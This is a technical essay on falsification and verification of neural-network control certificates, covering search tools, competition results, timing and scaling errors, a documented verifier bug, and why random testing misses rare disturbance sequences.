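Simulated annealing changes the current input at random and keeps every improvement. It also sometimes keeps a worse input to escape local minima, but does so less often as the search goes on. The tool ATheNA uses this method, but its score is a weighted average of the robustness value and a rule written by an engineer. In the levitating-magnet problem, 80% of the score comes from a rule that favours a low target height at 20 seconds. The team found such rules by reverse-engineering the models, so ATheNA's results partly reflect the team's insight into them.

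CMA-ES, an evolutionary method, draws a batch of inputs from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and stretches it towards the inputs that scored best. The tool ForeSee uses CMA-ES for its numerical search.

Bayesian optimisation suits simulations that take a long time. It fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to predict the score of each untried input and the uncertainty of that prediction. It then simulates an input whose score seems likely to be low or is highly uncertain. The tool Ψ-TaLiRo uses a version called ConBO-LS, which starts from 100 samples and searches for violations of all the tested model's requirements together, because a run that nearly violates one requirement may provide information about another.

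Surrogate methods search an approximation of the simulator that takes less computation to run. FReaK transforms the variables so that a linear model can describe them, then fits that model to simulated runs. It computes the set of states the model can reach and uses an exact optimiser to find the trajectory with the lowest robustness value. FlexiFal fits a decision tree that predicts the robustness value from the input, looks for branches that predict a negative value, and generates inputs that follow those branches. Both tools then simulate the original system with the inputs they found, because a violation in the surrogate does not prove that the original system has one. If the simulation shows no violation, they add data and fit the surrogate again.

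Language models are the newest optimisers. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues give a model the requirement, the signal names, the recent inputs with their scores, and the time at which each run came closest to a violation. In the car example, the model proposed a violating input on the first simulation in all ten trials. Knowing that a signal is called "throttle" helps a lot when the requirement is about speed. The test problems have also been public for years, so the model may have seen them in training. Compared with the tools in the 2025 competition, the method came first or joint first on 14 of 21 requirements, but it is weak on some problems, including the neural controllers discussed below.

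### When one signal hides another

Robustness values mix quantities with different units, and large numbers can mask small ones. One requirement for the simulated car is that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the car's speed must stay below 50 for the first eight seconds. A run violates this requirement if the engine stays below 3,000 throughout and the car still reaches 50 in the first eight seconds. The robustness value is the larger of two numbers: the peak engine speed minus 3,000, and 50 minus the car's peak speed in those eight seconds.

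Suppose that a run peaks at 3,400 revolutions and a speed of 45. The two numbers are 400 and 5, so the score is 400. Another run has the same engine speed but reaches a speed of 52. Its numbers are 400 and −2, so its score is also 400. The second run is more promising because it already meets one of the two conditions for a violation, but the optimiser receives the same score for both runs. Car speed affects the score only when the engine is within a few revolutions of its limit.

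ForeSee avoids the comparison by measuring only one part of the formula as a number and treating the others as simply true or false. The right part to measure is unknown at the start, so ForeSee uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries different parts and spends more effort on those that have worked well. For each choice, CMA-ES searches for an input that violates the formula.

In the 2026 competition's version with a fixed input format, random sampling and ForeSee both violated this requirement in all ten trials. Random sampling took an average of 472 simulations and ForeSee took 252. Ψ-TaLiRo succeeded in six trials and ARIsTEO, a surrogate tool, in four. Masking may explain why these two did worse than random sampling, but Khandait and colleagues do not test this. Ψ-TaLiRo also had to share its 1,500 simulations among all the car's requirements. The new tool CRLFal did best, with ten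 successes and an average of 53 simulations. It uses reinforcement learning and rewards each step for its contribution to a violation, which provides more information about a run than a single score would.

### Success rates on neural controllers

Two problems in the competition have neural controllers and published results from several tools. In one, a network must move a levitating magnet to a target height, and the tools choose how the target changes over 40 seconds. Whenever the error exceeds 0.005 plus 3% of the target, it must fall below that limit within two seconds and stay below it for one second. A second version of this requirement allows 4%, which makes violations harder to find. Teams choose the shape of the input signal in the free format, but must use exactly three constant segments in the fixed format.

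The table gives the number of successful trials out of ten in 2026, with the average number of simulations in brackets:

| Search method | Free format, 3% | Fixed format, 3% | Fixed format, 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 10 (39) | 10 (277) | no result |
| ARIsTEO | 3 (25) | 10 (129) | 4 (358) |
| ATheNA | 10 (198) | 10 (53) | 1 (305) |
| ForeSee | 10 (73) | 10 (127) | 5 (809) |
| Ψ-TaLiRo | 10 (367) | 10 (76) | 0 |
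| GLLMPro | no result | 10 (158) | 10 (170) |

GLLMPro, a new tool, prompts a language model for up to eight inputs at a time. The validator did not confirm the ARIsTEO and ATheNA results, for the reasons described earlier.

In the free format, none of the tools improved on random sampling. The averages leave out failed trials, which makes ARIsTEO appear faster than it was. If its seven failures each used all 1,500 simulations, it needed about 3,500 simulations per violation, compared with 39 for random sampling. In the fixed format, every tool needed fewer simulations than random sampling. The ranking of the tools also depends on the format, and Khandait and colleagues decline to name a winner. A tool's good results on one problem are therefore weak evidence that it will do well on another.

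The language-model method of Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues did poorly on the free-format problem. It found a violation in one of ten trials, after 97 simulations, while random sampling averaged 39 simulations. However, they had set a limit of only 100 simulations to save money. The input's name apparently gives the model little information about which sequence of target heights will cause a violation.

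The other neural controller regulates a steam condenser. The pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 from second 30 to second 35, while the input varies between 3.99 and 4.01. In 2026, no tool that tried this problem found a violation in any trial. Khandait and colleagues report that in the previous year's competition, FReaK found a violation in all ten trials of the free format, with an average of 45 simulations, and the validator confirmed all ten. The problem had not changed and FReaK did not take part in 2026, so that year's failures reflect the limits of the other tools' searches and are not evidence that the controller is safe.

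### Searching for a state that breaks a condition

Researchers searched for violations of a certificate's conditions before neural certificates existed. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) cites a 2014 paper, *Simulation-guided Lyapunov Analysis for Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, in which Kapinski and colleagues used simulated runs to construct candidate Lyapunov functions. They then searched for states where a candidate failed to decrease and used those states to improve it.

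Searching a neural network with projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes especially little computation because software can compute the network's derivatives. PGD starts from a random state and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that makes the violation worse. If a step leaves the permitted range, PGD moves the state back to the nearest permitted point. It usually runs from many starting points at once.

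For the small loop, the search tries to increase B(0.9x + w), with |x| ≤ 0.8 and |w| ≤ 0.1. At the starting point x = 0.3 and w = 0.02, both derivatives are positive, so the search raises both values, x in steps of 0.1 and w in steps of 0.02. After four steps, x = 0.7 and w = 0.1, and the next state is 0.73, which is not a violation. The fifth step raises x to 0.8 while w stays at its limit. The next state is then 0.82, which is above the 0.8 limit, so B is not a valid certificate. This search finds the violation in five steps, while random sampling needs about 720 tries. Every other starting point also leads to one of the two corners where a violation occurs, unless 0.9x + w is exactly zero, where both derivatives vanish.

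The search is this easy only because the small loop has no misleading local optimum. The spiral example of Liu, Liberzon and Zharnitsky, described earlier, is much harder to search. There V, the squared distance from the origin, falls at the rate 2V everywhere outside a disc of radius 0.01. The fall is slowest near the origin, so an attack that starts outside the disc heads toward the origin but finds no violation. An attack that starts well inside the disc can reach the centre, where V rises. If the starting points are spread evenly over the circle of radius 1, about one in 10,000 lands in the disc. Random sampling without gradients would have to hit the region where V rises, which has a radius of about 0.0001 and covers one part in 100 million of the circle. Using the gradient therefore makes the search about 10,000 times more efficient, provided the steps are small enough, but 1,000 starting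 points would still probably miss the fault.

Yang and colleagues use fast attacks of this kind to train controllers and Lyapunov functions together. The attacks find states where the conditions fail, and training corrects the failures. The verifier α,β-CROWN handles the proof after training. An earlier method, *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021), used mixed-integer programming, an exact optimisation method that finds the worst violation rather than just a nearby one. It takes more computing time and, as Yang and colleagues point out, requires approximating the plant's equations with piecewise linear ones. A counterexample for the approximation must then be checked against the original plant.

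A verifier can also search for violations. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to write a certificate condition as a single function F that must be positive throughout a box of states. The verifier computes a guaranteed lower bound on F. If the bound is positive, the condition holds throughout the box. Otherwise, the verifier splits the box and tries again on the smaller pieces, where the bounds are tighter.

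In the small loop, F = 0.64 − (0.9x + w)². For x between 0 and 0.7 and any permitted w, F is at least 0.107, so this one bound rules out a violation in that whole region. For x between 0.79 and 0.8 and w between 0.09 and 0.1, F is negative, so every point is a counterexample. α,β-CROWN returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown", whereas a gradient attack can only return a counterexample or nothing.

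### An exact search for ReLU barrier certificates

A more thorough search is possible when the certificate is a ReLU network, a common type whose neurons output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Wherever the same neurons are active, the network is a linear function, so the state space splits into flat-sided regions. In each region the certificate has the form h(x) = a·x + b, where the vector a gives the slope. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, use this to decide whether a certificate is valid. Their h has the opposite sign to B, so the certified set contains the states where h ≥ 0.

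Ren and colleagues study continuous loops ẋ = f(x) without disturbances. A run can leave the certified set only by crossing its boundary, where h = 0. This boundary has kinks where two linear regions meet, and h has no ordinary derivative there. They prove that the kinks need no separate treatment. Runs that start in the set stay in it if and only if a·f(x) ≥ 0 at every boundary point of every region that the boundary properly crosses or runs along. This condition means that the motion never points outwards across any flat piece of the boundary.

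The inequality allows a·f(x) to be zero, which caused trouble in the earlier example with B(x) = x³, where B had zero slope at the boundary. A ReLU certificate has a nonzero slope on each flat piece of its boundary, and Ren and colleagues explicitly assume that h has no plateau at zero.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Pick a point where h is positive and one where it is negative. Halve the line between them repeatedly until the two ends almost meet at the boundary, and identify a linear region there.
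2. Find the sides of this region that the boundary passes through, and move to the neighbouring regions. Repeat until no new region appears.
3. In each region, search for the lowest value of a·f(x) on the boundary.
4. If any value is negative, the certificate is false. If none is, ask a solver to prove that no negative value exists.

Steps 3 and 4 can lead to either a refutation or a proof of the certificate. A single point with a negative value refutes it, even if that value is not the lowest. Failing to find such a point does not prove the certificate, because the optimiser can get stuck in a local minimum. For linear loops, the minimum can be computed exactly, so no further proof is needed. For the nonlinear loops in their experiments, Ren and colleagues use dReal. If dReal finds a possible violation only within its numerical tolerance, the result is inconclusive. The conditions on the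 starting and unsafe sets are checked in a similar way.

Step 2 assumes the boundary is connected. If the certified set has a separate piece, the algorithm may never visit it. In continuous time this does not affect safety, which depends only on the piece that contains the starting states, because a run cannot jump between pieces.

Ren and colleagues tested 24 certificates for four systems with two to six dimensions, proving 17 correct and refuting seven. They compared their method with an exact one published by Zhang and colleagues in 2023, which also has to check combinations of regions that meet. Where ten regions meet at a point, there are 1,023 combinations, while the new condition needs at most ten checks. The older method cannot refute certificates. It verified five of the seven certificates for the two-dimensional system, assuming its optimiser had found the true minima, and gave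 no answer or ran out of memory on all the others.

The running time rises steeply with the number of regions. The smallest two-dimensional network, with 32 neurons, took 3.9 seconds. A six-dimensional one with only 24 neurons took 31,113 seconds, or more than eight and a half hours. Its boundary passed through 7,728 regions, and listing them took all but 13 seconds of that time. The certificate turned out to be false. One bad region is enough to refute a certificate, so testing each region as soon as it was found might have refuted this one much sooner, but the published algorithm lists all the regions first.

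All seven refuted certificates failed because the motion points out of the certified set somewhere on its boundary. The four systems themselves are safe. In the six-dimensional one, runs start within 0.2 of the origin and move straight towards it, and the unsafe set is more than six units away. In the other three, the equations also keep every permitted run far from the unsafe set. A search for runs that reach an unsafe state would therefore have found nothing wrong with any of the seven certificates, however long it ran.

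## Which certification errors does running the system expose?

Whether running the system exposes a certification error depends on how much the error changes the control loop's behaviour and on whether runs visit the states where the error matters. Some errors, such as those in the seven certificates that Ren and colleagues refuted, never lead to an unsafe run, while others show up in almost any run.

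| Error | What a run shows | When ordinary runs show it |
|---|---|---|
| The proof assumes different timing or dynamics | V rises, or the run misses a deadline | In almost any run if the change makes the loop unstable, otherwise only in runs that come close to a limit |
| The proof uses too coarse a time step | V rises once the simulator uses a finer step | In almost any run if the coarse step makes an unstable loop look stable |
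| The network's input or output has the wrong scale | The run soon departs from its expected path | Within one or two control periods for a large missing offset; for a wrong gain, only if the loop becomes unstable or the replay checks a convergence rate |
| A condition is missing | The run leaves the claimed set although every listed condition holds | When a sizeable share of the starting states leads out of the set |
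| A verifier bug lets a false condition through | A listed condition is false at some step of the run | When runs pass through the states where the condition fails |

### Different timing

The plant ẋ = x + u drifts away from zero without control. If the controller u = −3x responds continuously, the closed loop is ẋ = −2x. The function V = x² then changes at the rate 2xẋ = −4x², which is negative everywhere except at zero, so V proves that the loop is stable.

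Now suppose the controller reads the state every 0.8 seconds and holds its command in between. After a reading of x₀, the command stays at −3x₀ and the state follows

x(t) = (3 − 2e^t)x₀.

The state reaches zero after 0.405 seconds, but the command continues to drive it in the same direction. After ln 2 ≈ 0.693 seconds, the state is as far from zero as at the start, with the opposite sign. After 0.8 seconds, it is about −1.45x₀ and V has more than doubled, so replaying the first period is enough to reject the certificate. A run that starts at 0.01 exceeds 0.4 after ten periods.

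What a replay finds depends on the length of the period:

- Up to 0.405 seconds, V falls at every moment and the certificate's claim is true.
- Between 0.405 and 0.693 seconds, V rises towards the end of each period but is still lower at each reading than at the one before. The claim that V always falls is false, yet the loop is stable.
- Above 0.693 seconds, V is higher at each reading than at the one before, and the loop is unstable.

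In the middle range, the certificate passes a replay that records the state only at the readings but fails one that also records states in between. Just past the limit, with a period of 0.7 seconds, V grows by 5.6% per period, far more than any rounding error. Because this loop is linear, V grows by the same factor from every starting state except zero, so one period of one run is enough to expose the error. With a neural controller, the factor varies from state to state, so the run may have to visit particular states.

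The simulation must also hold each command constant between updates, as the real controller does. If the code calls the network inside the function that computes ẋ, it simulates continuous feedback, and its results will agree with the false certificate.

### A held command that helps

In the yearly competition for verification tools, timing changed a verdict in the opposite direction. The single pendulum starts 1.0 to 1.175 radians from upright and may be moving further away at up to 0.2 radians per second. It must reach the range of 0 to 1 radians within half a second, and the controller reads the state every 0.05 seconds.

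Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report that four tools proved this in 2025: CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and NNV, which had to divide the starting states into 1,400 boxes. immrax took part for the first time and found a run that misses the deadline, starting from the largest permitted angle and the highest permitted speed. Sasaki and colleagues report the same disagreement in 2026. Neither verdict is a bug, because immrax assumes continuous feedback and so checks a different closed loop.

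Neither report explains why a delayed response meets a deadline that an immediate one misses, but the linear example suggests a reason. A held command still reflects the larger deviation at the last reading, so it is stronger than a continuously updated one. With a reading every 0.05 seconds, the linear loop reduces the state to 33.9% of its starting value in half a second, compared with 36.8% under continuous feedback. If the effect on the pendulum is similarly small, it changes the result only for runs that finish close to the deadline, and a handful of random runs could easily show no difference.

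The other results support this reading. In both years, immrax proved four further requirements, and tools that assume sample-and-hold proved the same four. This count excludes attitude control, where the reports are inconsistent about immrax. The four requirements concern cruise control, a robot that avoids an obstacle, and two controllers that use a rotating weight to steady a cart on a spring. The cart's controllers hold each command for 0.5 seconds, ten times as long as the pendulum's, so a long hold need not change the verdict if the loop has enough margin.

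### Different dynamics

A proof can also simplify the plant's behaviour. In the competition's VerticalCAS problem, a system advises a pilot every second to climb or descend. The aircraft must stay more than 100 feet above or below another one at each of ten steps, whichever permitted acceleration the pilot chooses. Some tools cannot handle every choice, so the organisers allow a version in which the pilot always picks the middle acceleration or always picks the worst one.

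When the aircraft starts by descending at 22.5 feet per second, these assumptions lead to opposite verdicts. CORA and CROWN-Reach prove the requirement for the middle acceleration and refute it for the worst one. JuliaReach analyses only the middle acceleration and reports the case as verified. That result is correct for a pilot who always picks the middle acceleration, but it does not prove the full requirement.

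The aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above the other one, and if it kept descending at its initial rate, the gap would shrink to 84 to 88 feet within two seconds. With so little margin, a slightly weaker correction is enough to cause a violation. CORA refuted the worst case in 0.06 seconds. Choosing accelerations at random would be less reliable, because the choices could include enough strong corrections to keep the aircraft apart.

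The physical plant may differ from its model as well, but no simulation of that model can show it.

### Too coarse a time step

Verifiers for discrete time need an update rule, and the simplest way to get one is a forward Euler step. For the linear example with a period of h seconds, it gives x⁺ = x + h(x − 3x) = (1 − 2h)x. The table compares the factor by which each version of the loop multiplies the state in one period:

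| Period | Continuous feedback | Held command, exact solution | Held command, one Euler step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 0.905 | 0.897 | 0.900 |
| 0.3 s | 0.549 | 0.300 | 0.400 |
| 0.6 s | 0.301 | −0.644 | −0.200 |
| 0.8 s | 0.202 | −1.451 | −0.600 |

With a period of 0.05 seconds, the three versions agree to within 1%. At 0.8 seconds, the Euler version reduces V by 64% per period, while the exact solution more than doubles it. A verifier would correctly prove the Euler version stable for any period below one second, but the loop it approximates becomes unstable at 0.693 seconds.

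A replay with the same Euler step repeats the mistake, so the simulator needs a smaller step while still holding the command for the full 0.8 seconds. Two Euler steps per period give a factor of −0.92, four give −1.15 and eight give −1.29. The instability therefore appears only after the step is halved twice. The first halving does raise the factor's magnitude from 0.60 to 0.92, which is already a warning, so anyone who repeats a run with a smaller step should compare the numbers as well as the verdicts.

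The competition's discrete-time problems use this rule too. In the discrete pendulum, the new angle is the old angle plus 0.05 times the old speed, so a change in torque affects the angle one step later than in the continuous version. A controller that barely meets its deadline in one version could therefore miss it in the other.

### Wrong scaling

A network's raw output often has to be converted into a command, and the proof and the running system may differ in how they do this. For one controller of the cart on a spring, the command is the output minus 10. For the other two, it is the output times 11. The model car's commands are its controller's two outputs, each minus 20.

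A missing offset of this size shows up immediately when the system runs. The cart's first controller sets the rate of change of the weight's rotation speed and holds it for one second. If a programmer forgets to subtract 10, the speed after the first second is exactly 10 higher than it should be. Several tools have proved that the correct loop keeps this speed between −2 and 2, so the faulty loop reaches at least 8 by the end of that second from any starting state. In the model car, the same mistake turns the car by an extra 4 radians in the first 0.2 seconds.

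A wrong gain is easier to miss. In the linear example with continuous feedback, the controller u = −kx makes the loop ẋ = (1 − k)x, which is stable for every k above 1, and the correct gain is 3. If a scaling error divides the gain by 11, the state grows and V rises from the start. If the error only halves the gain, V still falls along every run and REPLAY-LYAPUNOV reports nothing, although the loop has lost most of its margin. The mistake is detectable if the certificate also includes a convergence rate, because V drops to about 2% of its starting value in one second with the correct gain but only to 37% with half the gain.

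The replay must use the same conversion as the deployed controller. If the verifier and the simulator share faulty conversion code, their results will match but both be wrong. In the spacecraft-docking problem, the designers built the conversions into the network as extra layers, so anyone who loads the network gets them too.

### A claimed region that runs can leave

*Lyapunov Neural Network with Region of Attraction Search* (2024) points out that the Lyapunov conditions alone do not keep a system safe, because the state may move arbitrarily far before it settles. Safety also requires a region of attraction that no run can leave. Some earlier work, including *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, certifies the part of a checked box where the Lyapunov function V is below its lowest value on the edge. Yang and colleagues found that a run may still jump out of the box with this method.

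The following example shows how this can happen. The box runs from −3 to 3, and straight lines connect these values of V:

| x | −4 | −3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V(x) | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The loop halves any state from −3 to 0.8. From 0.8 to 1.2, the next state falls linearly from 0.4 to −4. Any state of 1.2 or above goes to −4, and a run that reaches −4 stays there. V falls at every state in the box except the target, so a verifier will correctly confirm that condition.

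The lowest value of V on the edge is 1, and V is below 1 in two separate intervals, from −3 to 0.667 and from 1.5 to 3. Runs that start in the first interval converge to zero. Runs that start in the second interval jump to −4 on their first step and never return. The second interval makes up 29% of the certified states, so a few random starts will almost certainly expose the error.

The separate interval is essential. If the loop is continuous (nearby states have nearby next states) and the certified set is in one piece, no state in the set can jump out of the box. If one did, a path within the set would connect the target to that state. The next states of the points on this path would form another path, from the target to a point outside the box, which would have to cross the box's edge. At the crossing, V would be at least as high as its lowest edge value and therefore higher than before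 the step, which is impossible because V falls at every step from inside the box. The gap in the older method can therefore produce a false certificate only if the certified set has several pieces or the controller switches abruptly, so a tester should start runs in every piece.

Yang and colleagues say that the method in *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (Wu, Kantaros and colleagues, 2023) has this gap, but the theorem published in that paper avoids it. The theorem uses the lowest value of V over a band outside the box, wide enough to include every state that the system can reach in one step. In the example this value is 0.2, so the certified set shrinks to the states between −0.6 and 0.133, all of which converge.

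*Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) extends certified regions beyond the domain on which the networks were trained, without retraining. Running the system from states in the added part directly tests such an extension.

### A fault at a corner

A missing condition can apply to only a few points and still affect most runs. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2023) studies functions that restrict which commands a controller may give. At the boundary of the certified set, the controller must choose a command that keeps the state inside. The paper's example is the plant ẋ₁ = x₁ + u, ẋ₂ = −x₁ + 5x₂, which is safe within distance 3 of the origin. The certified set is the diamond |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 1, which a ReLU network with four neurons can represent.

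The usual test for smooth functions uses the function's slope at each boundary point to check whether a suitable command exists there. The diamond passes this test on all four sides, but the function has no single slope at the corners, so the test does not cover them.

Yet most runs leave the diamond. Inside it, x₁ is never more than 1, so whenever x₂ is above 0.2, it rises until the state is outside, whatever the controller does. By symmetry, x₂ falls whenever it is below −0.2. These two regions make up 64% of the diamond, and a run that starts at x₂ = 0.5 leaves within 0.2 seconds. No command works at the top corner, because the right side of the diamond requires a command of at most −5 and the left side requires one of at least 5. Randomly chosen boundary points would almost never include a corner, but nearly two out of three randomly started runs expose the fault.

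Leaving the diamond violates a condition, but the state may still be safe. The controller can stop x₂ from rising only if x₁ is at least 5x₂, which is possible within the safe distance only if x₂ is at most 0.588. Starting states with x₂ above 0.588 or below −0.588 make up 17% of the diamond, and from these the system eventually enters the unsafe set under any controller.

Zhang and colleagues constructed this example to show that the smooth test is insufficient, so it refutes a method of checking, not a certificate that anyone had relied on. Ren and colleagues make a related criticism of two other verification methods, from 2022 and 2024, which both treat the slope of ReLU as a step function although ReLU has no slope at zero. *SEEV* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) describes a verifier that reports failures at corners separately from failures on flat sides and from unsafe states inside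 the certified set. The learner then adds all three to its training data.

### Verifier bugs and a published correction

If a bug makes a verifier accept a false condition, a run can expose the error only if it passes through states where the condition fails. Smaller errors require longer runs and pushes closer to the maximum. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts B(x) = x² − c² for the small loop x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + w(t), whose true limit is 1. A constant push at the maximum of 0.1 refutes c = 0.8 at step 16, c = 0.999 at step 66 and c = 0.999999 at step 132. A constant push of p never takes the state beyond 10p, so it must exceed 0.0999 to refute c = 0.999. For errors this small, giving the verifier deliberately false certificates is a more direct test.

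The best-documented correction of a published neural certificate concerns a much larger error. Wu and colleagues reported the first automated method to produce a provably stable controller for a drone that moves in a vertical plane. The drone's state has six variables, each between −1 and 1. Training took 13 hours on average and succeeded every time. The verifier was supposed to skip only the states around the target in which all six variables were within 0.1 of zero, which make up one millionth of the whole region.

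Yang and colleagues found that the code mistakenly applied the 0.1 limit to the smallest of the six variables instead of the largest, so it skipped every state in which at least one variable was within 0.1 of zero. The verifier therefore never checked 47% of the states (1 − 0.9⁶). Yang and colleagues reproduced the published results with this faulty code, which was online on 10 December 2023. Wu and colleagues had corrected it by 29 December, but the corrected program could not complete training for the drone.

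A replay might have exposed the problem without anyone reading the code. Every run that settles at the target ends in the unchecked region, so a replay would test whether V falls there too. Single steps from random states would also have been a good test. If V had failed to fall in 1% of the unchecked region, about 640 random steps would have had a 95% chance of finding a violation. But Yang and colleagues do not report any state where the original V fails, so the original certificate is unproved but could still be true. The failed retraining shows only that the method did not find a valid replacement.

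A second verifier would not necessarily have caught the error, because it could be given the same incomplete region. Yang and colleagues ran their own verifier, α,β-CROWN, on that region to compare speeds fairly. It took 217 seconds, compared with 1,935 for the original verifier, but it checked no additional states. A simulation does not need a region as input, because the run itself determines which states it visits.

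Few corrections of this kind are documented, and this one came from inspecting code, not from a violating run. Yang and colleagues also mention reports of errors and reproducibility problems in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, a 2019 paper by Chang, Roohi and Gao, but do not describe the errors. So few cases are weak evidence of how many published certificates are false, because someone has to rerun or recheck a certificate to find an error.

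## Why can testing miss rare disturbance sequences and small unsafe regions?

Random disturbances almost never drive the small loop x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + w(t) out of its certified set, |x| ≤ 0.8, because nearly all of them would need to have the same sign for at least 16 steps.

### Random pushes cancel out

If the tester draws each w independently and uniformly from −0.1 to 0.1, the variance of w is 0.2²/12 ≈ 0.00333. Each step multiplies the variance of x by 0.81 and adds 0.00333, so the variance of x settles at 0.00333/0.19 ≈ 0.01754. The long-run standard deviation is about 0.13, so the edge of the certified set is six standard deviations from the mean.

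Uniform variables are sub-Gaussian, meaning that a standard bound on the tails of the bell curve also holds for them and for their weighted sums. At any given step it gives

P(|x| ≥ 0.8) ≤ 2 exp(−0.8² / (2 × 0.01754)) ≈ 2.4 × 10⁻⁸.

Ten thousand runs of 100 steps visit a million states, so together they have at most a 2.4% chance of exposing the false certificate.

The real chance is far lower, as an exact calculation for step 16 shows. Sixteen full pushes take the state to 0.8147, so the pushes can fall short of 0.1 by a weighted total of only 0.0147. The sequences that manage this fill a tiny corner of the 16-dimensional cube of all sequences, and an equal corner lies opposite. Their share of the cube is

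2 × 0.0147¹⁶ / (16! × 0.9¹²⁰ × 0.2¹⁶) ≈ 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

No number of random 16-step runs that anyone could afford would hit it.

Constant pushes expose the error easily. A constant push of p drives the state towards 10p, so every push above 0.08 in size eventually breaks the certificate. Such pushes make up a fifth of the permitted range, so ten randomly chosen constant pushes have an 89% chance of including at least one. The runs must be long enough, since a push of 0.081 takes 42 steps to break the certificate.

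Real disturbances are often not independent from step to step, so an event with a chance of 10⁻²⁶ under independence can still matter. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) lists wind gusts, hostile agents and unmodelled friction among the disturbances a bound has to cover. A gust can last for many control periods, and a wrong friction value causes an error in the same direction for as long as the motion continues. The certificate is also supposed to hold for every sequence, so a single exception, however unlikely, makes it false.

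Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, trained a network to steer a simulated Zeppelin around obstacles in uniformly random turbulence. The Zeppelin flew 30,000 evaluation steps without crashing. They then verified the network, expecting it to be safe or nearly so, and found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. The danger appears only under particular sequences of turbulence, which uniform sampling almost never produces. Training used the same random turbulence, so those sequences were also very rare in training.

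### Signals that a search cannot express

Constant pushes work for the small loop because its state keeps its sign from step to step. Flip the sign, as in an earlier example, and the loop becomes

x(t+1) = −0.9x(t) + w(t).

The worst disturbance now alternates and again takes the state out of the certified set at step 16. A constant disturbance never takes |x| beyond 0.1.

Falsification tools usually hold each disturbance value for several steps, to keep the number of control points small. The table shows the limit that |x| can approach, or the largest value it reaches, when the search may choose any permitted value for each hold:

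| Each push lasts | Original loop | Flipped loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 steps | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| 3 steps | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 4 steps | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| 5 steps | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| the whole run | 1.00 | 0.10 |

With pushes held for five steps, even a perfect optimiser would find that the flipped loop stays within 0.28. More simulations would not help, because no signal with that hold breaks the certificate. Shortening the hold may not reveal the problem either. Someone who cut it from four steps to two would see no improvement and might conclude that the signal was already fine enough.

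The yearly falsification competition has a case that looks similar. One requirement is that the simulated car's gearbox must stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. Khandait and colleagues report results for Part-X, the search method that also estimates how common violations are. When Part-X joined its control points with smooth curves, it found no violation in ten trials and gave an upper limit of zero for the share of violating inputs. When it used signals that jump between constant levels, it found a violation in all ten trials, after 13 simulations on average, and estimated that 22% to 59% of the inputs violate the requirement.

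The two estimates are consistent because they apply to different sets of signals. A jump in the throttle or brake probably makes the gearbox shift back at once, while a smooth curve changes too slowly to do so. Khandait and colleagues don't test this explanation. Jumps are not always better. For the same requirement on second gear, Part-X needed about six simulations with smooth curves and 67 with jumps.

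A search can also restrict the input values it tries. FalCAuN allows only throttle positions of 0, 50 and 100 at its control points. It found no violation of the rule that the car must stay below a speed of 50 for eight seconds if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions, although random sampling found violations in all ten trials of the same format. The coarse throttle positions are one possible reason. Extreme values are enough in the small loop because it is linear, but here full throttle raises the engine speed past the limit and no throttle leaves the car too slow to break the rule.

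*An Active Learning Approach to the Falsification of Black Box Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) proposes starting with constant signals and adding control points one at a time. Each new point adds two unknowns, its time and its value. This order suits the original loop, where the first round succeeds. The flipped loop needs a separate value for almost every step, so the search would first try many rounds of harmless signals. Giving every step its own value from the start removes the blind spot, but the search must then cover the 16-dimensional cube with its tiny corners, which requires guidance from the loop's equations or a good score.

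### Computing the worst sequence

Backward recursion avoids guessing by starting from the violation. It first finds the states that one push can move beyond 0.8. In either version of the loop, a full outward push takes |x| to 0.9|x| + 0.1, so these are the states with |x| above (0.8 − 0.1)/0.9 ≈ 0.778. Two pushes are enough when |x| is above (0.778 − 0.1)/0.9 ≈ 0.753. The threshold falls to 0.029 for 15 pushes, and 16 pushes are enough from any state, including the start at zero.

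The recursion also gives the disturbance, which at each state is the push that leads into the next set. This push always has the same sign as x in the original loop and the opposite sign in the flipped loop. The recursion produces the alternating pattern without anyone having to choose control points.

In continuous time, this calculation is called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) sets it up as a game between the controller and the disturbance. A value function V(x, t) gives the margin of safety from state x when both play as well as possible. If V is positive, the controller can keep the system a positive distance from failure. Otherwise, the disturbance can force a failure before the time limit whatever the controller does.

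A positive V shows only that some controller is safe, so a certified network, which is one fixed controller, may still be unsafe. To test the network itself, one substitutes it into the plant's equations, which leaves the disturbance as the only free input. In the game, the disturbance may also react to the controller's current command. This gives it no advantage against a fixed network when nothing else is random, because one can calculate every command in advance. The worst disturbance is then a sequence that testers can store and replay.

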